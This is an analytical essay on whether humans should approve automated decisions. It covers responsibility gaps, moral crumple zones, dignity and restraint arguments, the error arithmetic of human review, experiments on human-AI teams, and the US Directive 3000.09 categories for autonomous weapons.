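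Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers another reply to Sparrow, based on what the commander controls. He adapts Nozick's test, so that she controls an outcome if, across all relevantly similar situations, it happens when she gives the order and does not happen when she doesn't. By this test she does not control whether the drone hits the farmer's lorry, because in a slightly different situation it would have attacked another vehicle or none. But she does control whether there is a drone on the road that may attack something. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer is obviously responsible, even though he cannot choose which one dies.

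A commander usually has better motives than the killer, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers on a dangerous attempt to save a climber. The climber and a ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but he still has to explain why he took the risk, and he may owe the families an apology. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, which does not always mean being blameworthy. The commander's explanation may not satisfy the farmer's family, because she can tell them why she sent a drone to that road but not why it targeted him.

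Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that a responsibility gap can arise only when everyone has taken proper care. An engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify its risks is to blame for any injuries it causes, however unpredictable it was. She is also to blame if she knew of a serious risk and ignored it, or if she wanted someone to get hurt. The gap therefore does not excuse carelessness, and Sparrow's fear that commanders would commit war crimes without punishment is unfounded.

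Königs also questions whether a death with nobody to blame is so terrible. He thinks respect for the enemy matters much less than saving even one life, and that an army can show respect in other ways, for example by building monuments to the dead or holding a minute's silence. This is the least convincing part of his case, because the family would still not know who decided and why. He is more convincing when he says that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, and that this might even require autonomous weapons.

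These replies weaken Sparrow's argument. It still supports a rule that a named person must make every decision to deploy a weapon with care and answer for it, but it doesn't show that somebody has to approve each attack. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, reaches a similar position. He would prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop, but thinks some with a human on the loop may be acceptable under strict conditions.

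### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow saw that if an army closed the gap formally, by declaring that the commander is always responsible, it would risk punishing officers for things they could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has since shown that something similar already happens to people who work with automated systems. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

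One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the wings lost lift. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The pilots could not feel through their controls that they were pulling in opposite directions. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

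American news reports concentrated on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening and gave less attention to the sensors, which had a known problem that Airbus had begun to fix on other aircraft. Elish points out that the rules for approving autopilots made this emphasis likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

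The same thing happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Video showed her looking down shortly before the crash. The police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and he did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving.

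Elish allows that these operators may have made mistakes. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But they had no instrument that showed the level of cooling water directly, and the tank they used to estimate it misled them. She also thinks operators sometimes escape blame. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the press blamed the computer. The fault had come to light after months of inquiry, and the technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents in which the operator could see some sign of trouble.

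Her cases limit what the responsibility argument can justify. When an official signs suspensions she has no real chance to examine, the agency has someone to blame, and the people who chose the threshold are harder to hold to account. The argument supports keeping a person in the decision only when she can really judge the case. Otherwise the public may be better off with no official in the loop and the agency's managers openly answerable for what the system does.

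### Dignity

Suppose the drone never makes a mistake and a general accepts responsibility for everything it does. Some people would still object, because a machine would be deciding who dies. Their argument can be put in three steps:

1. A decision to kill respects the victim's dignity only if whoever makes it can understand what a human life is worth.
2. A machine cannot understand this.
3. Therefore a machine must not decide to kill anyone.

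Asaro (2012) made an early and influential version of the argument in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, writing that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life" (quoted in Kahn, 2022). Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons cannot understand or respect the value of a life because they are not alive, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points. Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity" (cited in ICRC, *Autonomous weapon systems*, 2018).

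Someone who thinks advanced AI could come to understand the value of life would reject the second step, but the first is easier to attack. Armies have long killed people with weapons that understand nothing. A gunner who fires artillery at a road at night may not know whom the shell will hit, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it, possibly years after the soldier who laid it has gone home. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's later work, Jenkins and Purves argue that the supposed moral line between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion.

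Landmines are a poor example for defenders of autonomous weapons. Sparrow thinks they are wrong for the same reason as autonomous weapons, since nobody takes responsibility for who steps on them. Many states have also agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. Artillery is a better example. A gunner can't weigh a particular farmer's life, but she or her commander can ask whether a road is worth shelling when farmers use it. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone can ask the same question. The only difference is that the drone then sorts the vehicles on the road and picks one.

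The sorting may not make things worse. A shell could hit any vehicle on the road, while the drone is at least meant to spare the civilian ones. The farmer would probably rather drive past the drone than through shelling. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that being chosen to die is different from being unlucky, and that only someone who understands the choice should make it. That view is coherent, but it would also condemn many human decisions. An operator who approves a strike after a glance at her screen may be able to understand the value of a life but not stop to consider it, and the soldiers in the Iraq survey who regarded every non-combatant as an insurgent had stopped trying to consider it.

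Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), bases his case on what an army expresses towards its enemies by using autonomous weapons. Königs points out that Sparrow admits this is partly a matter of convention, and replies that we should change the convention if autonomous weapons turned out to save lives. Conventions can still matter a great deal. The law of war forbids soldiers to mutilate corpses, though the dead feel nothing, and few people would want to abolish that rule. But nobody has to accept extra deaths to keep it. If human decisions led to more civilian deaths than machine decisions did, defenders of dignity would have to say how many extra deaths they would accept to keep the principle.

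The artillery objection is also much weaker outside war. Police do not use artillery, and we expect an officer who shoots a suspect to have considered that person and the threat he posed. This may be why Heyns's argument seems more convincing when applied to law enforcement than to the battlefield. A weaker version of the argument applies to the benefits claimant. She has an interest in having someone hear her explanation, and the law gives people in her position some rights to receive reasons and to contest a decision.

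### Restraint of power

The last argument concerns the people who give the orders:

1. A government that wants to use force unlawfully needs many people to carry out its orders.
2. Some of those people will refuse, delay or tell somebody.
3. Machines obey whoever controls them.
4. Therefore a government that replaces those people with machines removes a check on its own power, and people should keep the decision to use force.

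The massacre at My Lai, in South Vietnam, supports both sides of the argument. In March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers there. A few soldiers refused to fire. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and called in other aircraft to carry the villagers to safety. But most of the killing went ahead because enough soldiers were willing to take part.

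Arkin's evidence about soldiers is similarly mixed. It shows that soldiers do act as a check on the use of force, but not one that anyone should count on in a particular case. He cites a study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned those figures, and reluctance to shoot an enemy differs from refusing an unlawful order. If the figures are even roughly right, though, soldiers are less obedient than their generals might like. In the Iraq survey, however, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

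Arkin's own research suggests a further objection. He designed software meant to keep a robot's use of force within the law of war. A robot running it would refuse every order to shoot prisoners, unaffected by fear of officers or loyalty to fellow soldiers. If it also reported what it saw, it could be a better check than soldiers are.

Whether a machine's refusal can restrain a government depends on who can change the software. A government that wants a thousand soldiers to fire on a crowd has to persuade or frighten each of them, and any of them may talk to a journalist. With a thousand robots, it needs only a few engineers and a software update. The refusal restrains the government only if the government cannot remove it, so somebody else, such as a court or a foreign manufacturer, must control the rules. Some governments might accept this for their police, but it's hard to imagine many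 accepting it for their armies. Whoever controlled the rules would also have a dangerous power.

Automation may also weaken restraint in the people who remain involved. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because official authorisation and routine already make killing easier and the technology strengthens both effects. It also argues that supporters of more humane machines too readily imagine ideal conditions of use. The concern about restraint is plausible, but it also applies to some systems with a person in the loop, since an operator who approves strikes all day is also doing routine, authorised work.

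The restraint argument therefore requires something different from the others. One careful operator is enough to catch a misidentified lorry, but a check on power exists only if the government depends on the cooperation of many people who can refuse without ruining their lives. If a single loyal officer approves a thousand strikes, the government faces hardly any check, even though a human approved every strike.

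### If the machine were accurate enough

Suppose the drone's software becomes better than any operator at telling a lorry full of shells from one full of flour, on every road where the army uses it. The reliability argument then no longer supports requiring a human to approve the identification. If operators were wrong more often than right when they overruled the software, the argument would support forbidding them to overrule it, because each mistake could kill a farmer.

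The responsibility argument becomes weaker but still applies. Fewer farmers die, and Simpson and Müller would be satisfied if the remaining risk were as low as technology allowed. But no software is perfect, and the better the engineers and commanders have done their work, the more likely it is that nobody is to blame for a death that still occurs. Sparrow would still consider that death a wrong, so better software can't remove his objection, though having a commander who must answer for sending the drone partly answers it.

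Accuracy makes no difference to the dignity argument. If the lorry is carrying shells and its driver is an enemy soldier, the drone has made no mistake, and Sparrow's question about who is to blame for a crime does not come up. Asaro and Human Rights Watch would still object that a machine decided to kill him. Someone could accept their objection and still think that the lives an accurate weapon saves outweigh it.

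The argument from human restraint gets stronger as drones become more accurate. If a government besieging a town ordered its drones to destroy every lorry bringing in flour, a human operator might refuse to take part, because starving civilians as a method of warfare is a crime. An autonomous drone would carry out the order, and a more accurate one would destroy more of the flour.

Article 36's point about proportionality also holds, because there is no correct answer for the drone to calculate. If it identifies both the shells and a school bus beside the lorry, it still has to decide whether the harm to the children would be excessive. Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, argues that the law's principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity already implicitly require human judgement, and his argument is strong at least for proportionality. Engineers could compare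 the drone's answers with those of experienced commanders, but this would measure only how often they agreed, and the commanders might be wrong about whether the harm to the children was excessive.

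## Whether human review improves decisions

The reliability argument rests on the assumption that a person who must approve each action corrects more mistakes than she adds. Whether she does depends on how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors she corrects, and how many of its correct answers she changes to wrong ones.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the benefits system flags 1,000 claimants for fraud, and an official either signs each suspension or releases the claimant. Let *e* be the share of flags that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong flags that she corrects, and *f* the share of correct flags that she spoils by releasing someone who really did hide a job. When she has finished, the share of wrong decisions is

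*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term of the sum is the machine's errors that she missed, and the second is the errors she added. Without her, the share of wrong decisions would have been *e*, so her review helps only if *ce* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the same official reviews flags at two agencies. At both, she corrects half of the wrong flags (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly overturns one in twenty correct flags (*f* = 0.05).

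| Per 1,000 flags | First agency (*e* = 0.20) | Second agency (*e* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 200 | 20 |
| Errors she corrects | 100 | 10 |
| Errors she adds | 40 | 49 |
| Wrong after review | 140 | 59 |

The official's review cuts the first agency's error rate from 20% to 14%, but almost triples the second's, from 2% to 5.9%. She reviews equally well in both agencies, but the second agency's software is more accurate, so every 1,000 flags include only 20 wrong ones for her to fix and 980 correct ones that she might wrongly overturn. If *c* is the share of wrong flags she corrects and *f* is the share of correct flags she overturns, her review reduces errors only when the software's error rate is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 9%.

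The formula allows only two answers, so rejecting a wrong one always produces the right one. But a reviewer choosing among ten answers can replace one wrong answer with another.

It also treats all errors as equally bad. At the second agency, the official saves ten innocent claimants and lets 49 fraudulent ones keep their payments. If wrongly stopping someone's income is more than 4.9 times as bad as missing a fraud, her review does more good than harm. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and by that ratio the agency should keep her review. But the agency might protect as many innocent people without her by raising the score at which the software flags claimants.

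The first agency's result could also reverse if one kind of error did more harm than the other. If the system flagged lorries, an operator with the same habits would spare 100 farmers and let 40 loads of shells through. Her review would do net harm if a load of shells killed more than two and a half times as many people as a wrong strike.

The least realistic assumption is that *c* and *f* stay fixed when the machine changes. As software improves, its remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and a reviewer who hardly ever finds one may stop looking. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. A reviewer who combined the evidence perfectly would do at least as well as the machine alone, but real reviewers may overlook how much their evidence overlaps with the machine's. If the official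 and the software rely on the same payroll record, her agreement adds no new evidence, though it may make her more confident.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite other available evidence. This bias lowers *c*. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues had people fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events when it gave no alert (errors of omission) and followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). People without the aid did better at monitoring.

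Later work found the same bias outside cockpits. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of London police officers using live facial recognition, who judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

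Human review is difficult partly because of the job itself. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation installs a machine because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check it. Their skills fade once the machine does the routine work, and they have to judge answers they might not have been able to produce.

People also reject good advice, which raises *f*. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed humans. Judges in several American jurisdictions often override recommendations to release defendants, and Green reports that this has increased detention rates.

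In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a figure as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't have to. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

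The extra work matters outside the laboratory because some agencies require officials to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval before overriding a recommendation. These requirements may discourage careless overrides, but they also make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. If the benefits agency wants honest review, approving a suspension should take as much effort as refusing it.

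### What experiments on human-AI teams found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). An agency that only compared its officials' performance before and after they received the software would probably report a success, and might never learn that the software did better without them.

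Combinations of people and AI outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). On decision tasks, where people choose from fixed options, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), but this result rests on 34 comparisons and could be due to chance.

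One set of experiments in the pool used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People working alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and reached 90% with the AI. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference must come from how well people corrected it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, human review will tend to be weakest in tasks that software does better than staff, which are the tasks agencies most want to automate.

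Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the data. By October 2026, the dataset had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The margins of error overlap with those of 2024, so the results don't prove that this loss has grown. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

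*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the earlier pessimistic result to too little attention to human learning. This objection is reasonable, because an official who finds out every month which of her decisions were wrong may get better at spotting bad flags, while a participant in a single short experiment has little chance to. The benefits agency can gain from this learning only if it tells the official which of her decisions were wrong.

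Human review can lower accuracy even when the AI's advice is very accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect lies with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. They must have overruled about 15% of the model's correct answers, or more if they also corrected some of its errors. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians with AI help likewise scored below the best models alone.

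In some recent studies, people working with AI did better than the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, outscored the model alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people guessed the answer to a question before seeing the AI systems' answers. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with just over a third for people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on the team.

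A trial based on court work in Los Angeles is closer to a high-stakes decision. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the court can give the creditor a default judgment, which may lead to deductions from the debtor's wages. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case file, which averages 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 92 requests for default judgments and found six that the court should have rejected because of defects but did not.

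They then gave 66 law students similar files, and half of them had an AI assistant. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted the passages in the file that supported it. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. They caught most of its mistakes and scored slightly above the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though that difference could be due to chance. On the seventh, whether the creditor had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, they scored 91% and the assistant scored 93%. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so the court's own staff might not do as well in four minutes.

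### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, others stress an official's discretion, and the most demanding ask for "meaningful" human input. He argues that hardly any of these policies rest on evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Later research by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) offers some evidence that they can't. In its experiment, personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

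Green's larger complaint is that ineffective rules requiring human review give lawmakers and the public a "false sense of security", so agencies can adopt software that they would otherwise have to repair or abandon. When the software harms someone, the agency can blame the official who signed off on the decision, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld defendant Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If the court did not trust COMPAS to change sentences, he argues, it should not have let judges use it.

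In another of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, a detective who rejected nine out of ten false matches would still accept about ten false matches in every hundred the system produced, and at most four true ones. Review would greatly reduce the errors but still leave more innocent suspects than guilty ones. Green would ban police use of the technology because he thinks it would violate civil liberties even if it were accurate.

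Green would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than remove human reviewers everywhere. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. It would run these experiments with laypeople first and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green would let the software do most or all of the work when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and would leave the decision entirely to people when it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable.

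Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the research. They cite operators who caught automated systems' errors, and argue that such a person needs knowledge, the power to change the outcome, enough self-control to stay attentive through a dull shift, and a desire to prevent the harm. They also treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. A reviewer can reduce serious risks while lowering average accuracy, as the official at the second agency does if wrongful suspensions are harmful enough.

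A judge can also make better decisions than an algorithm without its help. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomised trial in which a judge saw risk scores for some defendants and not for others. The scores did not improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, but replacing the judge with the scores or with a language model would have made the decisions worse. This supports Green's doubts about adding algorithms, but it is also a reason to be wary of removing the human because adding an algorithm did not help.

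The evidence on both sides comes mostly from artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. That weakens Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms and the case for the laboratory tests he wants agencies to run. He still seems right to put the burden of proof on agencies, because the results vary so much that an agency can't assume its own staff will resemble the successful law students. But failing the test shouldn't automatically mean removing the official, because she may be there to answer for the decision or to refuse an unlawful order, and neither role requires her to outperform the software on average.

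### Tested remedies

Warnings about automation bias do little to reduce it. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of the bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause it.

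One design change is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, concludes that in one-off decisions, methods of this kind, which interrupt automatic acceptance, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three such methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. People also tend to find the most effective versions frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). An official with thirty seconds per file also has no time to form her own view first.

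Explanations can help if they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. That may be why the assistant in the Los Angeles trial worked. A student could compare the date of a debtor's last payment with the quoted page much faster than she could search 55 pages for it. For the claimant, a link to the payroll entry and the dates when she did the work would be more useful than a paragraph on why the software flagged her.

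There is less evidence that showing people the AI's uncertainty improves their decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference, and in the lie-detection experiment it did not bring people up to the AI's level. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) instead took the questions where the AI was least sure and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

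An agency can measure *c* directly by planting known errors. In one such test, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. A reviewer who caught 30% of errors and made 5% of correct answers wrong would help only if the machine were wrong more than about 14% of the time. The agency would need roughly a hundred planted errors to measure *c* to within about ten percentage points, and files it knew to be correct to measure *f*.

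Planted errors can also show whether reviewers fail because they can check too little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on company figures, some of them falsified by the experimenter. The reviewer caught about a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. People may behave differently, but an agency could run the same test on its officials by giving them more time.

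Human review could reduce errors at the second agency if the official saw only some of the cases. Suppose the agency's software can select 100 of the 1,000 flags, and those 100 include 16 of the 20 errors. The official reviews only those, corrects eight errors and adds about four. This leaves about 16 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if nobody reviews anything and 59 if she reviews everything. But if the software picks the 100 at random, they will include only about two errors. She will correct one and add about five, leaving about 24 wrong decisions, which is more than with no review.

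The benefit of human review depends on whether the system can identify the outputs that are likely to be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about public services, where competent reviewers are not enough if they are sent the wrong outputs to review. Xu and colleagues tried sending people the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was less confident. This raised accuracy from 68.9% to only 69.3%, because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect selection could have added only about nine points. With a stronger model, there would probably be fewer such questions.

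Dividing the work within each case between people and AI may help more. Teams that did this performed better in the 2026 meta-analysis, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Xu and colleagues tested this by splitting hard questions into parts and sending people the parts on which the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. It did not rise on the three sets of questions about detecting deception, presumably because splitting a conversation into topics does not help anyone tell whether a speaker is lying.

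## Autonomous weapons: definitions and rules

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out in unusual public detail which parts of an attack the United States leaves to a person. It replaced a 2012 version and sorts weapons mainly by whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

### Three categories of weapon

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Some of these weapons are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

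A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets on its own, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. The operator is in the loop when she picks the target, but she may have no way to call the missile back after launch.

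A specific target group is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a type of target such as one model of tank. A commander who sends a drone after the six lorries in a photograph is therefore using it semi-autonomously. Sending it after any military lorry on the road before dawn would be autonomous use. The distinction may not help the farmer with his load of flour. If he is driving close behind the convoy and the software mistakes his lorry for one of the six, it has in effect selected him as a target, even though the mission still counts as semi-autonomous.

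The category also depends on intended use. A drone that can choose its own targets counts as semi-autonomous as long as the military does not intend to use it that way.

Lawmakers could draw the line elsewhere by changing a few words. A separate bill in the U.S. Congress would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without an operator. Any one of these functions would be enough, so a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by an officer would arguably count because it engages the ship by itself. This wider definition would cover the software that does much of the sorting before an operator chooses, but it would also put decades-old missiles in the same class as Russia's V2U.

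### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, but the directive does not define this phrase. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that described the standard as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement depends on where and how the weapon is used.

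The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. The controls must show trained operators which actions they have to take and which the weapon will take, and give them a clear procedure for switching functions off. A weapon must stop or ask for further instructions if its time runs out or it cannot keep to the intended area. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

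Of the six conditions for real judgement, these rules best cover competence. They partly cover information, since an operator must be able to see what the weapon is doing, but she may have no other source of information about the target. They set no minimum time for a decision and don't protect an operator who refuses to use the weapon. They also don't require anyone to approve each target, so an officer may exercise the appropriate level of judgement by deciding to launch a drone and leaving the rest to its software.

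The standard for reliability is flexible too. The directive requires the Pentagon to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean minimizing risk by never attacking. Simpson and Müller's much stricter condition is that the risk to civilians be as low as technology allows.

### Senior review

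Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

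In the first review, reviewers examine the design and plans to verify that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgement, that the method of selecting targets takes account of risks to everyone else, and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment. In the second, they check that tests and training have confirmed this, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the surroundings or the kinds of target requires a new review. For example, a drone bought to attack warships would need a new review if the army wanted to use it against lorries.

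Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only "materiel" (equipment) as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel
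- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by jamming it

Weapons in these groups must still meet the directive's other requirements. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapons. The last exception appears to cover software that only proposes targets to people.

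The directive regulates how the Pentagon approves weapons and bans none outright. A drone that searched a city for enemy fighters and killed them unaided would probably be hard to approve, but the three officials could approve it if they accepted the tests and the legal review. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. LawAI, a legal research group, counts a provision on these waivers among the notable AI measures in Congress's defence act for 2026.

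There is a reasonable case for this approach. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would have taken away defences that ships have relied on for decades, whereas a review can consider the particular weapon and its intended use. The approach's weakness is that the reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapon, and the directive doesn't require them to publish their decisions.

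### A ship's defences, a loitering munition and a swarm

The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on the order somebody gives it.

| Weapon and order | Who selects the target | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles while an officer watches and can stop it | Software | Operator-supervised | No |
| The same gun runs with nobody able to stop it | Software | Autonomous, unsupervised | Yes |
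| A drone searches an area for any enemy radar | Software | Autonomous | Yes |
| A drone attacks one radar that an operator has chosen | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A swarm attacks a particular tank formation | Operator selects the formation, software assigns the tanks | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A swarm attacks any tank it finds in a valley | Software | Autonomous | Yes |

The ship is the easiest case because few civilian objects fly straight at a warship as fast as a missile does, and the crew may have only seconds to respond. If an officer had to approve each shot, the ship could be lost. But the exemption is wider than this example suggests, because equipment includes crewed aircraft. The Patriot battery that killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 in 2003 had been running in automatic mode to protect ground forces against missiles, and that use might well qualify for the exemption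 today.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it has a target, then dives into it and destroys itself. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radar transmitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The American Switchblade 600 can pursue a target in its final dive even if it loses the radio link. Earlier versions are semi-autonomous because an operator flew them until that dive.

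It can be hard to establish afterwards which category applied. The Turkish company STM says a human operator carries out the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described how Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2 against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between drone and operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been working autonomously, which STM disputes. Inspecting the drone might not settle the question, because it might be able to operate both autonomously and under human control.

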